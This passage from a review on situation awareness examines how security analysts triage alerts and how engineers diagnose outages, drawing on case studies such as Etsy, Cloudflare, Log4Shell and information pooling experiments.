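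The second group took about 40 percent longer. A much smaller share of the alerts it escalated were real, with a median of 33 percent compared with 80 percent for the first group. Layman and Roden attribute this to how the volunteers adapted to seeing few real attacks, but having fewer real attacks to find could lower the share even if the volunteers' judgment stayed the same. A volunteer who escalates 80 percent of real attacks and 25 percent of harmless alerts would pass on 20 real attacks and about six harmless alerts from the first group's set, but about six real attacks and eleven harmless alerts from the second group's. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alerts correctly.

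Layman and Roden suggest that people miss noticeably more attacks only when attacks are very rare, which would reconcile their result with Sawyer and Hancock's. Real attacks in a SOC can be far rarer than in any of these experiments, so analysts may do worse than the volunteers. However, an hour-long session is too short to test a rate of one real alert in 13,000.

Alert fatigue develops over a longer period, as analysts who see many alerts that need no action start to respond more slowly or stop taking alerts seriously. Interviewees in Alahmadi and colleagues' study said they had little respect for tools that gave no reason for an alert. In older laboratory experiments that Layman and Roden cite, people who were told that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time acted on it about that often. When they had no way to check an alarm, they tended to obey all of them or ignore all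 of them. If analysts behave the same way, they will ignore nearly everything from a detector whose alerts are right 1 percent of the time. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from short experiments and from what analysts say about themselves. Measuring how many attacks analysts miss because of alert fatigue would require following them at work for months.

### Finding where the attack was lost

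In 2013, intruders installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm, which analysts in the company's SOC in Bangalore passed on to the main SOC in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis SOC took no action. Kokulu and colleagues describe the reasons for the inaction as unknown, though writers on SOCs often cite the case as an example of too many alerts. The Minneapolis analysts needed a shorter queue if they never got to the alarm, or better information about it if they read it and thought it was harmless.

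Some attacks never reach the queue, because no sensor recorded them or no rule matched. Of eleven successful attacks at the supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022, four raised no relevant network alert. In all four, the intruder had taken over a legitimate user's account, and the SOC learned of the attack from the account's owner or another source. Three of these intruders did little that a network sensor would detect. They stole a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails, for example. Better triage would not have helped, and the remedy is to keep an up-to-date list of machines, collect logs from machines whose logs are missing, and write rules for activity the existing sensors can record. For example, after the fourth intruder used the center's computers to mine cryptocurrency, the SOC wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught an internal user doing the same thing.

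Other alerts wait too long or never get read. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into one of the center's database servers through an account that had no password. Nothing flagged the break-in. Two minutes later the server began scanning other computers, and the attack eventually raised 1,101 alerts. An analyst recognized it and cut the server off at 7:11. The average machine on that network raised 0.14 alerts in four hours, so this server would have stood out in any list ranking machines by how unusual their alerts were.

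It helps to retire noisy rules, group related alerts and put the strangest first. More sensors would only have lengthened the queue. It also helps to have someone on duty at night, because more of the center's attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. Grouping can lose information, as when the monitoring software there combined many scans into one alert each and dropped the list of machines scanned. Software can also respond automatically when a pattern is clear enough, and the center now blocks one of this attacker's techniques that way. Target's tool could have deleted the malware, but the security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs are similarly wary of automatic responses.

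Finally, an analyst can open an alert and wrongly dismiss it. This is mostly a failure of comprehension, since she has perceived the alert, though she may also have overlooked a detail that would have changed her mind. Moosmann and colleagues gave twelve analysts half an hour to judge the six cases from their own SOC, using their normal tools. The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right, but gave a correct explanation for only 22. On the two real attacks, four of 24 decisions were wrong and one analyst left a case blank. In one of these attacks, the network had blocked a computer from contacting a server used to control malware, and three of the twelve analysts judged it a false alarm. One participant in the study justified a decision by writing that the "action was prevented". A blocked connection is a poor reason to close an alert, because something on the computer may still be trying to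 make outside connections.

True and false alarms are hard to tell apart, even in the researchers' own answers. They list one of the other cases as a false positive but say in a footnote that it was a true alarm, because that particular machine should never have produced such traffic. If it counts as a true alarm, the analysts made 54 correct decisions instead of 60.

Participants often said information was missing, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines. The remedy is therefore to show the machine's role, its owner and related events next to the alert, and to teach analysts to check several sources, as the best performers did. Confidence and years of experience did not reliably predict good explanations. Knowing the particular network may matter more. An earlier experiment cited by Layman and Roden found that this knowledge improved decisions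 more than general expertise did. Automated guidance may also help. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people judged 65 percent of alerts correctly without AI assistance and 87 percent with one form of it, although a second form brought no overall improvement.

Planting harmless test attacks in the alert queue would tell a SOC more about how often its analysts wrongly dismiss attacks than rechecking a random sample of closed alerts. At one real alert in 13,000, a sample of a thousand would usually contain none. Planted attacks might also improve detection, since Layman and Roden cite an experiment in which people trained on a set with many attacks later caught more attacks, with fewer false alarms, than people trained on a set with few.

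## How do engineers work out what is happening during an outage?

An SRE who gets paged usually knows that something is wrong, whereas a security analyst often has to establish that first. The SRE still has to find out what is wrong and what to do about it while customers wait. Woods and Nolan, in *You've Lost That Process Feeling*, describe the alerts engineers receive as weak, low-level and fragmented, so engineers have to do a lot of mental work to make sense of a developing incident. Researchers have studied that work mainly by reconstructing real outages.

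### An hour at Etsy

Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, reconstructed an outage at the online marketplace Etsy on December 4, 2014, during the holiday shopping season. Eight engineers worked on it, five from infrastructure and three from product teams. Allspaw collected their chat messages, dashboard logs, the times of their code changes, and the alerts. He then interviewed the engineers, using cues to help them remember. The records are more reliable than memory alone, but a dashboard log shows only that an engineer opened a graph, not what she noticed in it.

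*Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a blog summary of the thesis, gives the sequence of events. At 1:06 p.m., people began reporting that Etsy's homepage was showing generic popular items instead of personalized ones. At 1:18 an engineer saw that the request that filled the page's sidebar had become much slower. The team had built a switch for turning off the sidebar and agreed to use it before anyone knew what was wrong. At 1:21 an infrastructure engineer posted a log entry showing that a sidebar request had failed with status code 400 ("bad request"). By 1:32 the engineers had traced these errors to a single shop, which had closed and so had no data to return.

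Four minutes later, the engineers worked out why the homepage was requesting data on a closed shop. The shop belonged to an Etsy employee who had written a post for the company's blog, and the sidebar showed posts from the blog. Etsy's servers normally kept copies of recent answers to avoid looking them up again, but did not keep copies of errors. Every view of the homepage therefore set off a full request for the closed shop. The engineers took down the blog post and, shortly after two o'clock, turned the sidebar back on without its blog section.

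Allspaw's map of the diagnosis, reproduced in *Whispers in Chaos* (Reed, 2018), shows that the engineers made about a dozen guesses, including changes to the network, the load balancers and the structure of a database. For a while they suspected the shop featured on the homepage, but it was loading normally.

Allspaw identified three rules of thumb that the engineers used to decide where to look:

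1. Ask what changed. Look first for a recent software change that coincides with the trouble.
2. If no change fits, widen the search to anything that might be contributing.
3. To choose a direction, take the one that comes to mind most easily, because the symptoms resemble either a past incident that was hard to diagnose or any recent one.

A fourth rule was to trust a colleague's review more than automated tests when repairing the software. Twice the engineers released a change without waiting for the tests to finish. Allspaw also surveyed 32 engineers and concluded that this habit was not limited to this outage. One of them explained that undoing a change is safer than writing a new fix, because the old code has already run on the live site.

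The first rule, checking recent software releases, was not enough at Etsy because the trouble came from a closed shop and a blog post, which would not have appeared in a list of releases. The third rule, comparing the outage with remembered incidents, saves the most time but is also the riskiest, since the cause of the incident an engineer remembers best may not be the most likely cause of the current one.

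Allspaw calls this kind of reasoning abduction. The engineers start with what they have observed and look for the explanation that best accounts for it. They can only choose among explanations that somebody has thought of, so it helps to have eight people making suggestions.

The study covers one outage at a company where Allspaw was an executive. It shows that these engineers used the rules, but not how common the rules are elsewhere or whether people who follow them find the cause sooner.

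### Above and below the line

In March 2017 about twenty people from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium that included Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, met in New York to compare incidents. Their report, *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after a storm that stranded some of them there. It describes three incidents and presents a model of engineers' work that many SREs have since adopted.

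The picture has a horizontal line across the middle, with the software below it and the people who build and run the software above it. Each person has their own mental model of how the software works. The line represents the screens, keyboards and other interfaces through which people see and change the software, and they have no other way to do either. When a server runs out of memory, for example, an engineer sees only a number on a graph and infers the rest from her idea of how the server works. She then types a command and infers from the next screen what it did.

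Her awareness can therefore fail if either the screen or her model is wrong. In one of the three incidents, the screen was misleading. A service that hundreds of teams used to build and test software kept stalling. Its console showed that the message queue it relied on was healthy, and the company hosting the queue said the same. However, the engineers had found errors in the logs and knew the host had recently run short of capacity in the same datacenter. They moved to a new queue, and the service recovered.

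In another incident the engineers' model was wrong. They wanted to set up a single test server and changed the installation instructions to use the newest version of Apache, a web server program. They believed setting up one server could not affect the others. But an automatic process that ran every ten minutes began applying the same instructions to several hundred servers, where the new version would not start. Some of the monitoring tools also ran on Apache, so the engineers lost part of their view of the system when they needed it. A later review found that the site had stayed up on a few servers whose update process was broken.

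SNAFUcatchers explain such mistakes with "Woods' theorem", named after David Woods of Ohio State, who supervised the report. It holds that as a system becomes more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. This is an unproven generalization from cases, but it is plausible because a large service has more parts than anyone can learn, and each job teaches an engineer about different ones. Constant change makes this worse. The report mentions a site that its owners changed up to twenty times a day, so an engineer returning from a week's vacation could be a hundred changes behind.

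An outdated model does no harm until the engineer relies on the part that has changed, and she usually doesn't learn which part that is until an incident. The workshop's participants had all thought at some point, "I didn't know that it worked this way". SNAFUcatchers distinguish a situational surprise, which fits what someone already believes about the system, from a fundamental surprise, which overturns that belief. A disk that fills up a day early is a situational surprise.

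The third incident was closer to a fundamental one. A company's main server became so slow that even the simplest commands took minutes. The engineers checked that server, the other servers and the network, and found nothing unusual. The fault was in a separate system that collected logs. A program on the main server recorded every command typed on it, and each command had to wait while the program tried to send the record to the jammed log system. The engineers' own investigative commands therefore added to the problem. They did not consider the log system until late in the response, and stopping it solved the problem.

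In these incidents, the engineers did much of their searching with typed commands and raw logs, and they treated the more sophisticated monitoring tools as indirect. SNAFUcatchers point out that people usually set up monitoring for problems they anticipate, while the hardest incidents are those nobody anticipated. Dashboards should probably make it easy to get from a graph to the underlying records.

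Grayson (2019), in *Approaching Overload*, traced four more incidents through their chat logs and also found that engineers had gaps in their mental models, which they corrected as they responded. Her cases came from the same consortium, so her findings are not fully independent. The companies at the workshop chose which incidents to present, and engineers had contained all three before a full outage. Both sets probably leave out incidents that nobody ever understood.

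### Noticing, explaining and acting at once

Endsley's three levels suggest an orderly sequence, with the decision coming last. Woods describes a messier process, which he calls anomaly response. He developed this account in the 1990s from research on people who manage faults in complex systems, and Allspaw used it to analyze the Etsy outage. The diagram of anomaly response in *Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents* (Allspaw, 2021) comes from a 1991 NASA report.

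Anomaly response begins when an engineer notices behavior she did not expect. While she is still looking for explanations, she plans a response around the best one so far. She may also act simply to limit the damage, which Woods calls safing. Each action changes the system, and she checks whether it has the effect she predicted. If it doesn't, her explanation was probably wrong or incomplete, and the result gives her a new clue.

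Turning off Etsy's sidebar was a safing action because it removed a failing part from the page, but it also tested where the fault was. If the rest of the page then loaded normally, the engineers could be fairly sure that the fault was in the sidebar or something it depended on. SNAFUcatchers likewise describe interventions as experiments that test responders' mental models.

Woods's account differs from the three levels most clearly in how it treats action, because his responders learn much of what they know by doing something and watching the result. In his account, noticing also depends more on understanding, because responders can recognize a rise in errors as an anomaly only if they know how many errors are normal. Responders can also act sensibly with very little comprehension. At 1:19 the Etsy engineers did not know why the sidebar was slow, but they could predict that the homepage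 would work better without it.

The two accounts are compatible if the levels describe what a person knows at a given moment and anomaly response describes how she comes to know it. The levels are more useful for writing questions to test someone's awareness. Woods's account better explains why a responder acts in a particular order, but it is hard to test because almost any mixture of looking, guessing and acting fits it. Carim, Saurin and Dekker note in *How the cockpit manages anomalies* that only a few studies had applied Woods's model to aviation more than twenty years after he proposed it.

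SREs have a good reason to act early. Hochstein, a software researcher who became a reliability engineer, distinguished incident response from debugging in the June 2026 open letter *Dear researchers*. An engineer who is debugging wants to find the source of a problem and fix it permanently, but during an incident she wants to get the system healthy as quickly as possible, so she will undo a recent change on much weaker evidence.

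His example is an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. A new internal service was sending requests that each contained 15,000 to 20,000 items, and every item opened its own connection. The servers ran out of the port numbers that connections need. This produced so many error messages that they used up memory until the operating system shut the service down. Jim Calabro, a Bluesky engineer, got the network running again by spreading the connections over many more local addresses, which made more port numbers available. He did this before finding the cause, and later called the fix "insane" but effective.

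Acting before the cause is known can make an outage worse. A wrong explanation may lead to a change that causes a second fault, and a restart can wipe out evidence. The engineers at the STELLA workshop considered an action much riskier when they did not know the cause. Responders can also fixate on one explanation and ignore evidence against it, or jump between explanations without examining any of them properly. The pressure on them grows with time because a longer outage usually does more damage. Eventually, they may stop trying to understand the fault and concentrate on limiting its effects, for example by moving the whole operation to a backup site.

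### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers web pages for other companies and protects their sites from attacks. In November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019 and published a detailed post-mortem the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to start returning duplicate rows. The query built a configuration file for Cloudflare's bot detector, which helps distinguish human visitors from automated programs. Machines throughout the network load a new copy of the file every few minutes. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. The duplicate rows pushed the file over that limit, so the software crashed and people trying to visit customers' sites got error pages.

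The responders perceived the failure quickly. According to the post-mortem's timeline, the first errors reached customers at 11:28, although the main text gives 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They then had trouble comprehending the problem, because three of the things they saw were misleading.

| What responders saw | What it suggested | What was happening |
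|---|---|---|
| The network failed, recovered and failed again. | An attack, since internal faults rarely behave this way. | The query ran every five minutes. It produced a good or a bad file depending on whether it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. |
| Cloudflare's status page went down, though it ran on another company's systems. | Someone was attacking both. | It was a coincidence. |
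| Workers KV, a storage service, was returning errors. | The storage service was degraded and was causing failures elsewhere. | The storage service relied on the software that was crashing. |

Responders at first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. In the incident chat, they worried that it was a continuation of recent attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. This is an example of Allspaw's third rule, since the symptoms resembled something recent and memorable. The guess was reasonable at a company that constantly deals with attacks. The status page then led some of the team to believe it was an attack, but apparently not all of them, so responders probably understood the same outage differently.

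Engineers would have done better to ask what had changed, but the answer was hard to find. The change was to a database's permissions and took effect gradually, so an engineer who checked only for recent releases of the crashing software would probably have missed it. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reports that the error codes seen by outside observers indicated failures in processing on the servers rather than in network connections. This is some evidence against an attack, but it isn't conclusive, because a server overwhelmed by traffic can return similar errors.

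Cloudflare does not explain exactly why the team stopped suspecting an attack, and its timeline never mentions an attack. According to the timeline, the team spent the first hour and a half investigating high traffic and errors in the storage service and trying to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 they let the storage service bypass the crashing software, and the errors decreased. This limited the damage and also gave the team a reason to suspect that software.

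By 13:37 the team was confident that the bot detector's file had triggered the outage. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files and tested an older one, which worked and confirmed their explanation. They had installed it across the network by 14:30, and most traffic returned to normal. According to the timeline, the main outage lasted about three hours, and the team took more than two hours to reach a confident explanation.

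The responders' projections depended on which explanation they believed. An attacker might give up or change targets, but a bad file would keep coming back until someone stopped the query. As the permissions reached more of the database, good files became rarer, and eventually every new file was bad. Merely replacing the file would have helped for a few minutes at most. Even after the team had found the right explanation and made the repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed Cloudflare's customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30, and engineers had to add capacity. The post-mortem does not mention whether anyone predicted this.

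*Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on Hochstein's blog, treats the outage as a case of saturation, in which part of a system reaches a limit. Grayson found saturation in all four of her cases and reports that overload is hard to see as it spreads. Woods and Nolan recommend alerts for saturated resources. If someone had thought to set an alert for when the file reached its limit of 200 features, it would have led the responders almost straight to the cause.

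Cloudflare's account is unusually open, but the company wrote it for customers within hours of the repair. It mostly calls the responders "we", so readers can't tell who believed what, or for how long. SNAFUcatchers call public reports "pale and stale" compared with what insiders know.

### What practitioners still lack

In a letter to researchers, Hochstein asks for case studies of how engineers diagnose incidents and limit the damage. He finds the best work in safety science, which covers fields such as aviation and emergency medicine, and would like more research on software specifically. Companies often record each incident's cause and duration, which are easy to count, but Hochstein thinks most of the insight is in the details these records leave out.

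Few such case studies exist. Allspaw examined one outage, the STELLA workshop examined three incidents, and Grayson examined four. Maguire's work on how teams coordinate covered 62 incidents, but they came from only four organizations. Companies that open their records to researchers probably take learning from incidents more seriously than most, so their engineers may also be better at it.

Hindsight can distort a reconstruction of an outage. Once a researcher knows that a closed shop slowed down Etsy's homepage, the engineers' questions about the network look like a waste of time, though they were sensible at the time. Grayson also had only the chat logs, which leave out whatever people thought but did not type, and no direct records of what the software was doing. A company could help future researchers by asking responders to post their leading explanation, and how sure they are of it,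 every ten minutes or so during an incident.

Hochstein also wants better ways to combine signals that are ambiguous or contradict one another. Even a healthy system produces some errors, so an error found during an outage may be unrelated to the outage. During the Bluesky outage, Calabro saw that data was getting lost between a cloud provider and the company's datacenter, and he wrote on the public status page that an outside provider was to blame. The data loss was real but had not caused the outage. Engineers may also not know how many customers an incident affects. Companies often give their own staff early versions of new features, so employees may see a fault that nobody else does. Some engineers check Downdetector, a public website that collects complaints about outages, to see whether their own service is down. AI diagnosis tools, which Hochstein calls hit-and-miss, give engineers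 another signal to weigh.

Hochstein would also like help with moving between dashboards. Decades ago, researchers who studied control rooms developed the idea of visual momentum, which is how easily people can keep their bearings as they go from one display to the next. Hochstein has yet to see anyone apply it to the dashboards in his field. Finally, he would like help for people who join an incident late. They may find a long stream of chat messages and a shared document, with no easy way to tell which parts of the document are still true.

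## Does awareness belong to one person or to the whole team and its tools?

An engineer who joins an incident late has to learn what the team knows, but no one person may know all of it. For example, one responder may have read the logs and another phoned a supplier, while the most useful graph is on a dashboard that neither has opened. Researchers disagree about whether such a team is aware of the situation, because they define team awareness differently.

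Individual SA is what one person perceives, understands and expects. Shared SA is what several people have in common, and it matters for facts that more than one of them needs. Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which every member has the SA that their own job requires. Members don't all have to know the same things, but the whole team can fail if one of them lacks the SA their job requires.

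Cooke, Champion and colleagues (2013), in *Cyber situation awareness and teamwork*, think this definition is insufficient for teams whose members have different specialties. They see team SA as coming from interaction. Suppose one analyst knows that someone is flooding a server with traffic, and another knows of two similar attacks on a different network. Each may know everything their own job requires, but the team can't recognize the larger attack until they talk.

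The British ergonomist Neville Stanton and his colleagues argue that situation awareness (SA) belongs to the whole system of people and tools, which they call distributed SA. Tyworth, Giacobe and colleagues (2013) explain in *A human-in-the-loop approach to understanding situation awareness in cyber defence analysis* that, in this view, a person and a program can have different awareness and share it only as far as their goals overlap.

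### Three people and a payment link

Suppose an online shop starts losing a few payments at 3 p.m., and three people respond. Nadia, a network engineer, sees that one of the two links to the payment provider has failed and that the other is at 60 percent of capacity. Tom, who maintains the checkout software, knows that the software retries each failed payment up to five times. Ruth, the incident commander, knows that the company will email a discount code to two million customers at 4 p.m.

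Together, these facts mean that new customers and repeated payments will overload the remaining link soon after four. Nobody mentions the facts, because each seems minor. At 4:02 the load passes 90 percent, a monitoring program automatically moves half the traffic to a backup line, and customers notice nothing.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Individual SA | Good on the present, poor on the future | Each person understands their own part, but nobody predicts the overload. |
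| Shared SA | Low | All three know only that some payments are failing. |
| Team SA (Endsley) | Depends on what each job requires | It is good if Tom needed to know only about the checkout software, and poor if he also needed to know about the email. |
| Team SA (Cooke) | Poor | The three had all the facts between them and never combined them. |
| Distributed SA | Good | The program detected the load and acted in time. |

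Endsley's judgment depends on a list of situation awareness requirements, which a goal-directed task analysis can produce before the incident. Someone who writes the list afterwards will be tempted to include whatever turned out to matter.

Awareness spread across people and machines is harder to check, and Tyworth and colleagues write that it is unclear how to measure it. Some researchers judge how well the team coordinates, and others measure performance instead. Judged by performance, the shop did well even if the backup line was free only by chance.

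### What analysts tell each other

Security analysts often work near each other but don't collaborate. *Team-based cyber defense analysis* (Champion, Rajivan and colleagues, 2012) found that analysts' main difficulties were team structure, communication and information overload. The researchers interviewed ten experts at a workshop, watched US Air Force Academy cadets defend a network in an exercise, and attended a hacking competition with 86 teams. A pilot study in the CyberCog simulator gave similar results.

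Cooke and colleagues describe competitors who worked on problems their teammates had already solved, or got stuck and told nobody. Some professional analysts had a financial reason to keep quiet because their employers rewarded individuals for important discoveries. Secrecy rules also caused trouble. One government analyst explained that an alert could become classified once it looked suspicious enough, sometimes above the clearance of the person who had flagged it. That person could then no longer use it to recognize similar alerts.

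These observations show how information can fail to reach a colleague, but not how many attacks a SOC misses as a result. Ten interviews is a small sample, and the students in the competition hadn't had years to learn who on their team knew what. Cooke and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teams whose members shared all the responsibilities did better than teams of specialists. This suggests some overlap in knowledge is worth the duplicated effort.

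Analysts who talk to each other may still discuss the wrong things. Psychologists have found that groups tend to discuss what most members already know and neglect what only one member knows, a pattern called information pooling bias. Rajivan and Cooke (2018) tested for it with thirty teams of three in *Information pooling bias in collaborative security incident correlation*. Rajivan's dissertation, *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (2014), describes the experiment in detail.

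The participants were recruited on a university campus, and Rajivan trained them in the basics of computer attacks. Each participant got eight attack reports. Four described attacks that at least one teammate also had a report on. Two were unique clues, each describing one part of a larger attack whose other parts were in the two teammates' reports. The last two were unrelated to any other report. After ten minutes of reading, the team had 25 minutes to discuss the reports and work out which large attacks were under way.

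In the first round, 63 percent of mentions were of shared reports and only 16 percent were of unique clues. About 21 percent were of unconnected reports, so the teams talked more about noise than about the two hidden attacks. Teams that spent more of their discussion on unique clues tended to identify more attacks overall.

Rajivan and Cooke report that teams were three times more likely to discuss incidents that most members knew about. The study's design explains part of this difference. Half of the 24 reports were shared and a quarter were unique clues, so a team that mentioned every report equally often would have made twice as many mentions of shared reports in total. On average, each shared report got about twice as many mentions as each unique one. This is still a clear bias, especially since the twelve shared reports covered only five different attacks.

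In the second round, ten teams kept using slides, ten used a wiki, and ten used a visual tool that Rajivan designed. The tool displayed everyone's reports as cards, drew lines between related ones, and greyed out cards that the team had discussed for a while.

| Tool | Mentions of shared reports | Mentions of unique clues | Unique clues identified, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 63% | 19% | 1.8 |
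| Wiki | 67% | 17% | 0.8 |
| Visual tool | 50% | 30% | 3.7 |

Rajivan chose the lines between the visual tool's cards by hand from the scenario he had written, so the tool displayed connections that the other teams had to find for themselves. This makes its success less impressive. Software would have to find the connections among thousands of real alerts, and would draw many false ones. Giving people a wiki to share their reports did not get them to discuss information that only one of them had, and this result is probably more useful to a SOC.

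Experienced analysts might recognize an important clue more readily than Rajivan's volunteers did, but the volunteers had 25 minutes set aside for discussion, which many analysts never get. The experiment also supports defining team SA as Cooke does, rather than as the sum of individual knowledge, because every team held all the clues, yet most of the unique ones went unidentified.

### One vulnerability, several pictures

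In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. Andreasson (2026) describes in *Log4Shell from the inside* how one large organization responded, based on a case study she and three colleagues published in 2025. The Stockholm School of Economics identifies the organization as a major Swedish public-sector body in *Cyber situation awareness during an emerging cyberthreat*. For the case study, the researchers interviewed ten staff members, from the duty officer to the IT director, and studied internal documents.

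On Thursday, December 9, the technical lead of the organization's computer emergency response team (CERT) heard about a possible vulnerability from a colleague elsewhere. The CERT sent a warning with instructions the next day. On Saturday, a supplier reported that the vulnerability had been exploited, the media described the internet as being "on fire", and one manager hired a private security firm. A task force met on Sunday, and staff began listing the servers that ran the vulnerable software.

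By Monday the CERT was meeting four times a day. Each time, it drew up a common operational picture, a document intended to give everyone the same view of the incident. Staff adapted these pictures as they passed them from the CERT manager to the chief information security officer and then to the IT director. Meanwhile, the incident manager's task force held its own meetings. On Monday the CERT also had to withdraw its earlier instructions because more versions of Log4j turned out to be vulnerable.

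Later, the CERT manager learned of a miscommunication with the supplier. The supplier did have the vulnerable software, but nobody had exploited it. The chief information security officer became less alarmed as the staff found no evidence of an attack.

Andreasson lists three challenges: sharing information took effort, there was no common picture for the whole organization, and inaccurate information was in circulation. Solving the second could have made the third worse, because an organization-wide picture on Saturday evening would have spread a false report of an attack to everyone. Staff would have had shared SA in the sense that they agreed, but they would all have been wrong. A common picture should therefore show where each statement came from and whether anyone has checked it. For example, "The supplier reports an attack, and we have found no sign of one in our logs" would have been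 far more useful than "exploited".

The study relies on interviewees' memories and on documents from one organization. The researchers chose four of the ten interviewees and found the other six through referrals, so people outside that circle may have had a different experience. Nobody tested what staff believed at the time, but the documents show how the official picture changed from day to day.

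### Can an incident commander keep up?

Google's incident-management system deals with scattered knowledge by putting one person in charge of the overall picture. Laura Maguire, who studies how engineers coordinate, argues that this can slow a response. Her 2019 article in ACM Queue opens with an outage that drew ten responders within ten minutes. In the first seven minutes, they proposed eight explanations and rejected five. They also notified a community of more than 77,000 users and opened tickets with three other support teams.

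Each new helper takes up the team's time before contributing anything. Someone has to decide what skill is missing, find out who has it and is free, reach that person, wait for an answer, explain the situation and give them access to the right tools. This is a small burden in a quiet incident, but in a fast one the people who have to do it are already overloaded.

Maguire accepts that an incident commander can work well when events move slowly, few people are involved and the outcome is fairly predictable. In a harder incident, the commander has to follow the technical details closely enough to anticipate what will happen next while also directing everyone else. Each task takes time from the other, so decisions start to pile up waiting for the commander.

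Responders often move to a private chat where they can think without interruption. Maguire's term for this habit is the title of a 2023 blog post, *The Allspaw-Collins effect*. The engineers in the private chat may understand the fault well, while everyone else, including the incident commander, works from outdated information. Companies often treat these chats as a breach of procedure and try to stop them. Maguire would rather let small groups form and help them report their progress to the main response group.

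*The Secret Lives of SREs* (Maguire, 2020) bases its claim that incident command can be counterproductive on 62 responses in four organizations. Studying real incidents was a sensible way to find out how people coordinate, but it makes cause and effect hard to separate. A difficult outage can overwhelm a commander and last a long time even if the commander isn't causing the delay. Comparing similar incidents with and without a commander would be more convincing.

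Christina Schulman, an engineer at Google, said on the company's site reliability podcast that Google has specialists who coordinate large incidents, so the people who understand the systems are free to diagnose the fault. This takes some of the load off the commander, though a coordinator still has to understand enough to know whom to call. Maguire, a guest on the same episode, said a commander can also politely ask a vice president to leave if the executive's presence is making engineers afraid to admit what they don't know.

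The disagreement is mostly about how much should pass through one person. A commander who approves every step needs nearly complete individual SA, which nobody can maintain in a fast outage, while one who mainly makes sure the right people are talking needs much less.

### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

After an accident, investigators sometimes conclude that the operator lost situation awareness. In *Situation Awareness* (Flach, 1995), the American psychologist John Flach warned against treating this as a cause. Suppose engineers spend an hour fighting an attack that isn't happening. Saying they did so because they lost situation awareness is circular if the only evidence of the loss is that they spent an hour fighting a nonexistent attack. Flach called this kind of explanation "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". He did not object to using the term to describe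 a problem that researchers then try to explain.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued more broadly that ideas such as SA and complacency are folk models, which replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into parts that researchers can measure. Such ideas are also hard to refute, because almost any bad outcome can count as evidence of poor awareness. Dekker later objected on moral grounds that talk of poor SA blames the person at the controls for problems that the whole system created. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, trace many of their field's troubles to the habit of treating people as components of a work system.

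Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support SA and that researchers can measure it separately from performance. A researcher can pause a simulation before anything goes wrong, ask operators about the state of the system, and compare their answers with the truth. If operators who answered badly then cope worse with a sudden failure, their poor awareness helps explain why. This reasoning isn't circular, because the researcher measured their awareness before the failure. If the scores did not predict how well operators coped, that would count against the idea.

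This is a good answer for simulations, but not for most accident reports. Nobody stopped the real incident to question the responders, so an investigator usually infers what they knew from what they did, and Flach's warning applies fully to that practice. Chat messages or notes are better evidence because they record what people believed before they knew the outcome.

Endsley replied to Dekker in 2015 that operators need SA to do their jobs and that the concept is scientifically sound. Investigators who find that someone lacked awareness can then ask why. The cause may be a confusing display, too much work or a missing log, none of which is the operator's fault.

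In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Stanton's colleagues answered Dekker differently. They conceded his point if SA means a faulty part inside one person's head, but argued that systems, rather than people, lose SA. On that view, an investigator should ask which information existed, who or what had it, and why it did not get where it was needed.

Endsley argues that objects cannot be aware of anything. For her, a fact in a report or on a screen is only data until someone takes it in. Defenders of the distributed view reply that people have always used tools to extend their thinking, and that it makes little sense to study engineers without their notes and dashboards.

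Each view is right in some cases, depending on who has to act. When the monitoring program moved the shop's traffic to a backup line, it didn't matter whether Nadia knew about the load. If she had been the only one who could move the traffic, a correct reading on a dashboard she hadn't opened wouldn't have helped.

### Explaining the Cloudflare outage

During the Cloudflare outage, responders suspected an attack, but the cause was a configuration file that a permissions change had made too large. The table compares these positions by showing what each would add to Cloudflare's post-mortem. The repairs and predictions in the table are inferences from the theories.

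| Position | What went wrong | Repair | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They lost SA", given as a cause | Responders did not understand the outage. | More care or training | None |
| Endsley's three levels | They perceived the errors quickly but misunderstood them. | Show recent changes, including those to databases, next to the errors. | Responders with this display will more often name the right cause when asked partway through. |
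| Shared SA | Some suspected an attack, and others apparently did not. | Post the leading explanation and the evidence for it. | Responders will do less conflicting work. |
| Team SA as interaction | Someone knew about the permissions change, but the team did not connect it with the crash. | Call in the people who made recent changes. | Teams that hear from them early will find the cause sooner. |
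| Distributed SA | The file's size and the limit were both in the system, but the responders had neither in view. | Have the software reject an oversized file, keep the last good one and raise an alert. | The same fault will cause no outage, even if nobody understands it. |
| Flach, and Dekker and Hollnagel | Misleading signs made an attack a reasonable guess. | Find out why the signs misled people, and remove or explain them. | Other engineers who see the same signs in the same order will also suspect an attack. |

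Only the first row is empty. Endsley and her critics would look at much the same evidence, and one experiment could test both views. A researcher could replay the outage for engineers who don't know what happened, pause it at intervals and ask what they think is happening. Endsley's supporters would want to know whether a better display improved the engineers' answers, and her critics would want to know why the wrong answers seemed right. The critics' approach is better for writing a post-mortem because it makes the writer reconstruct what people saw.

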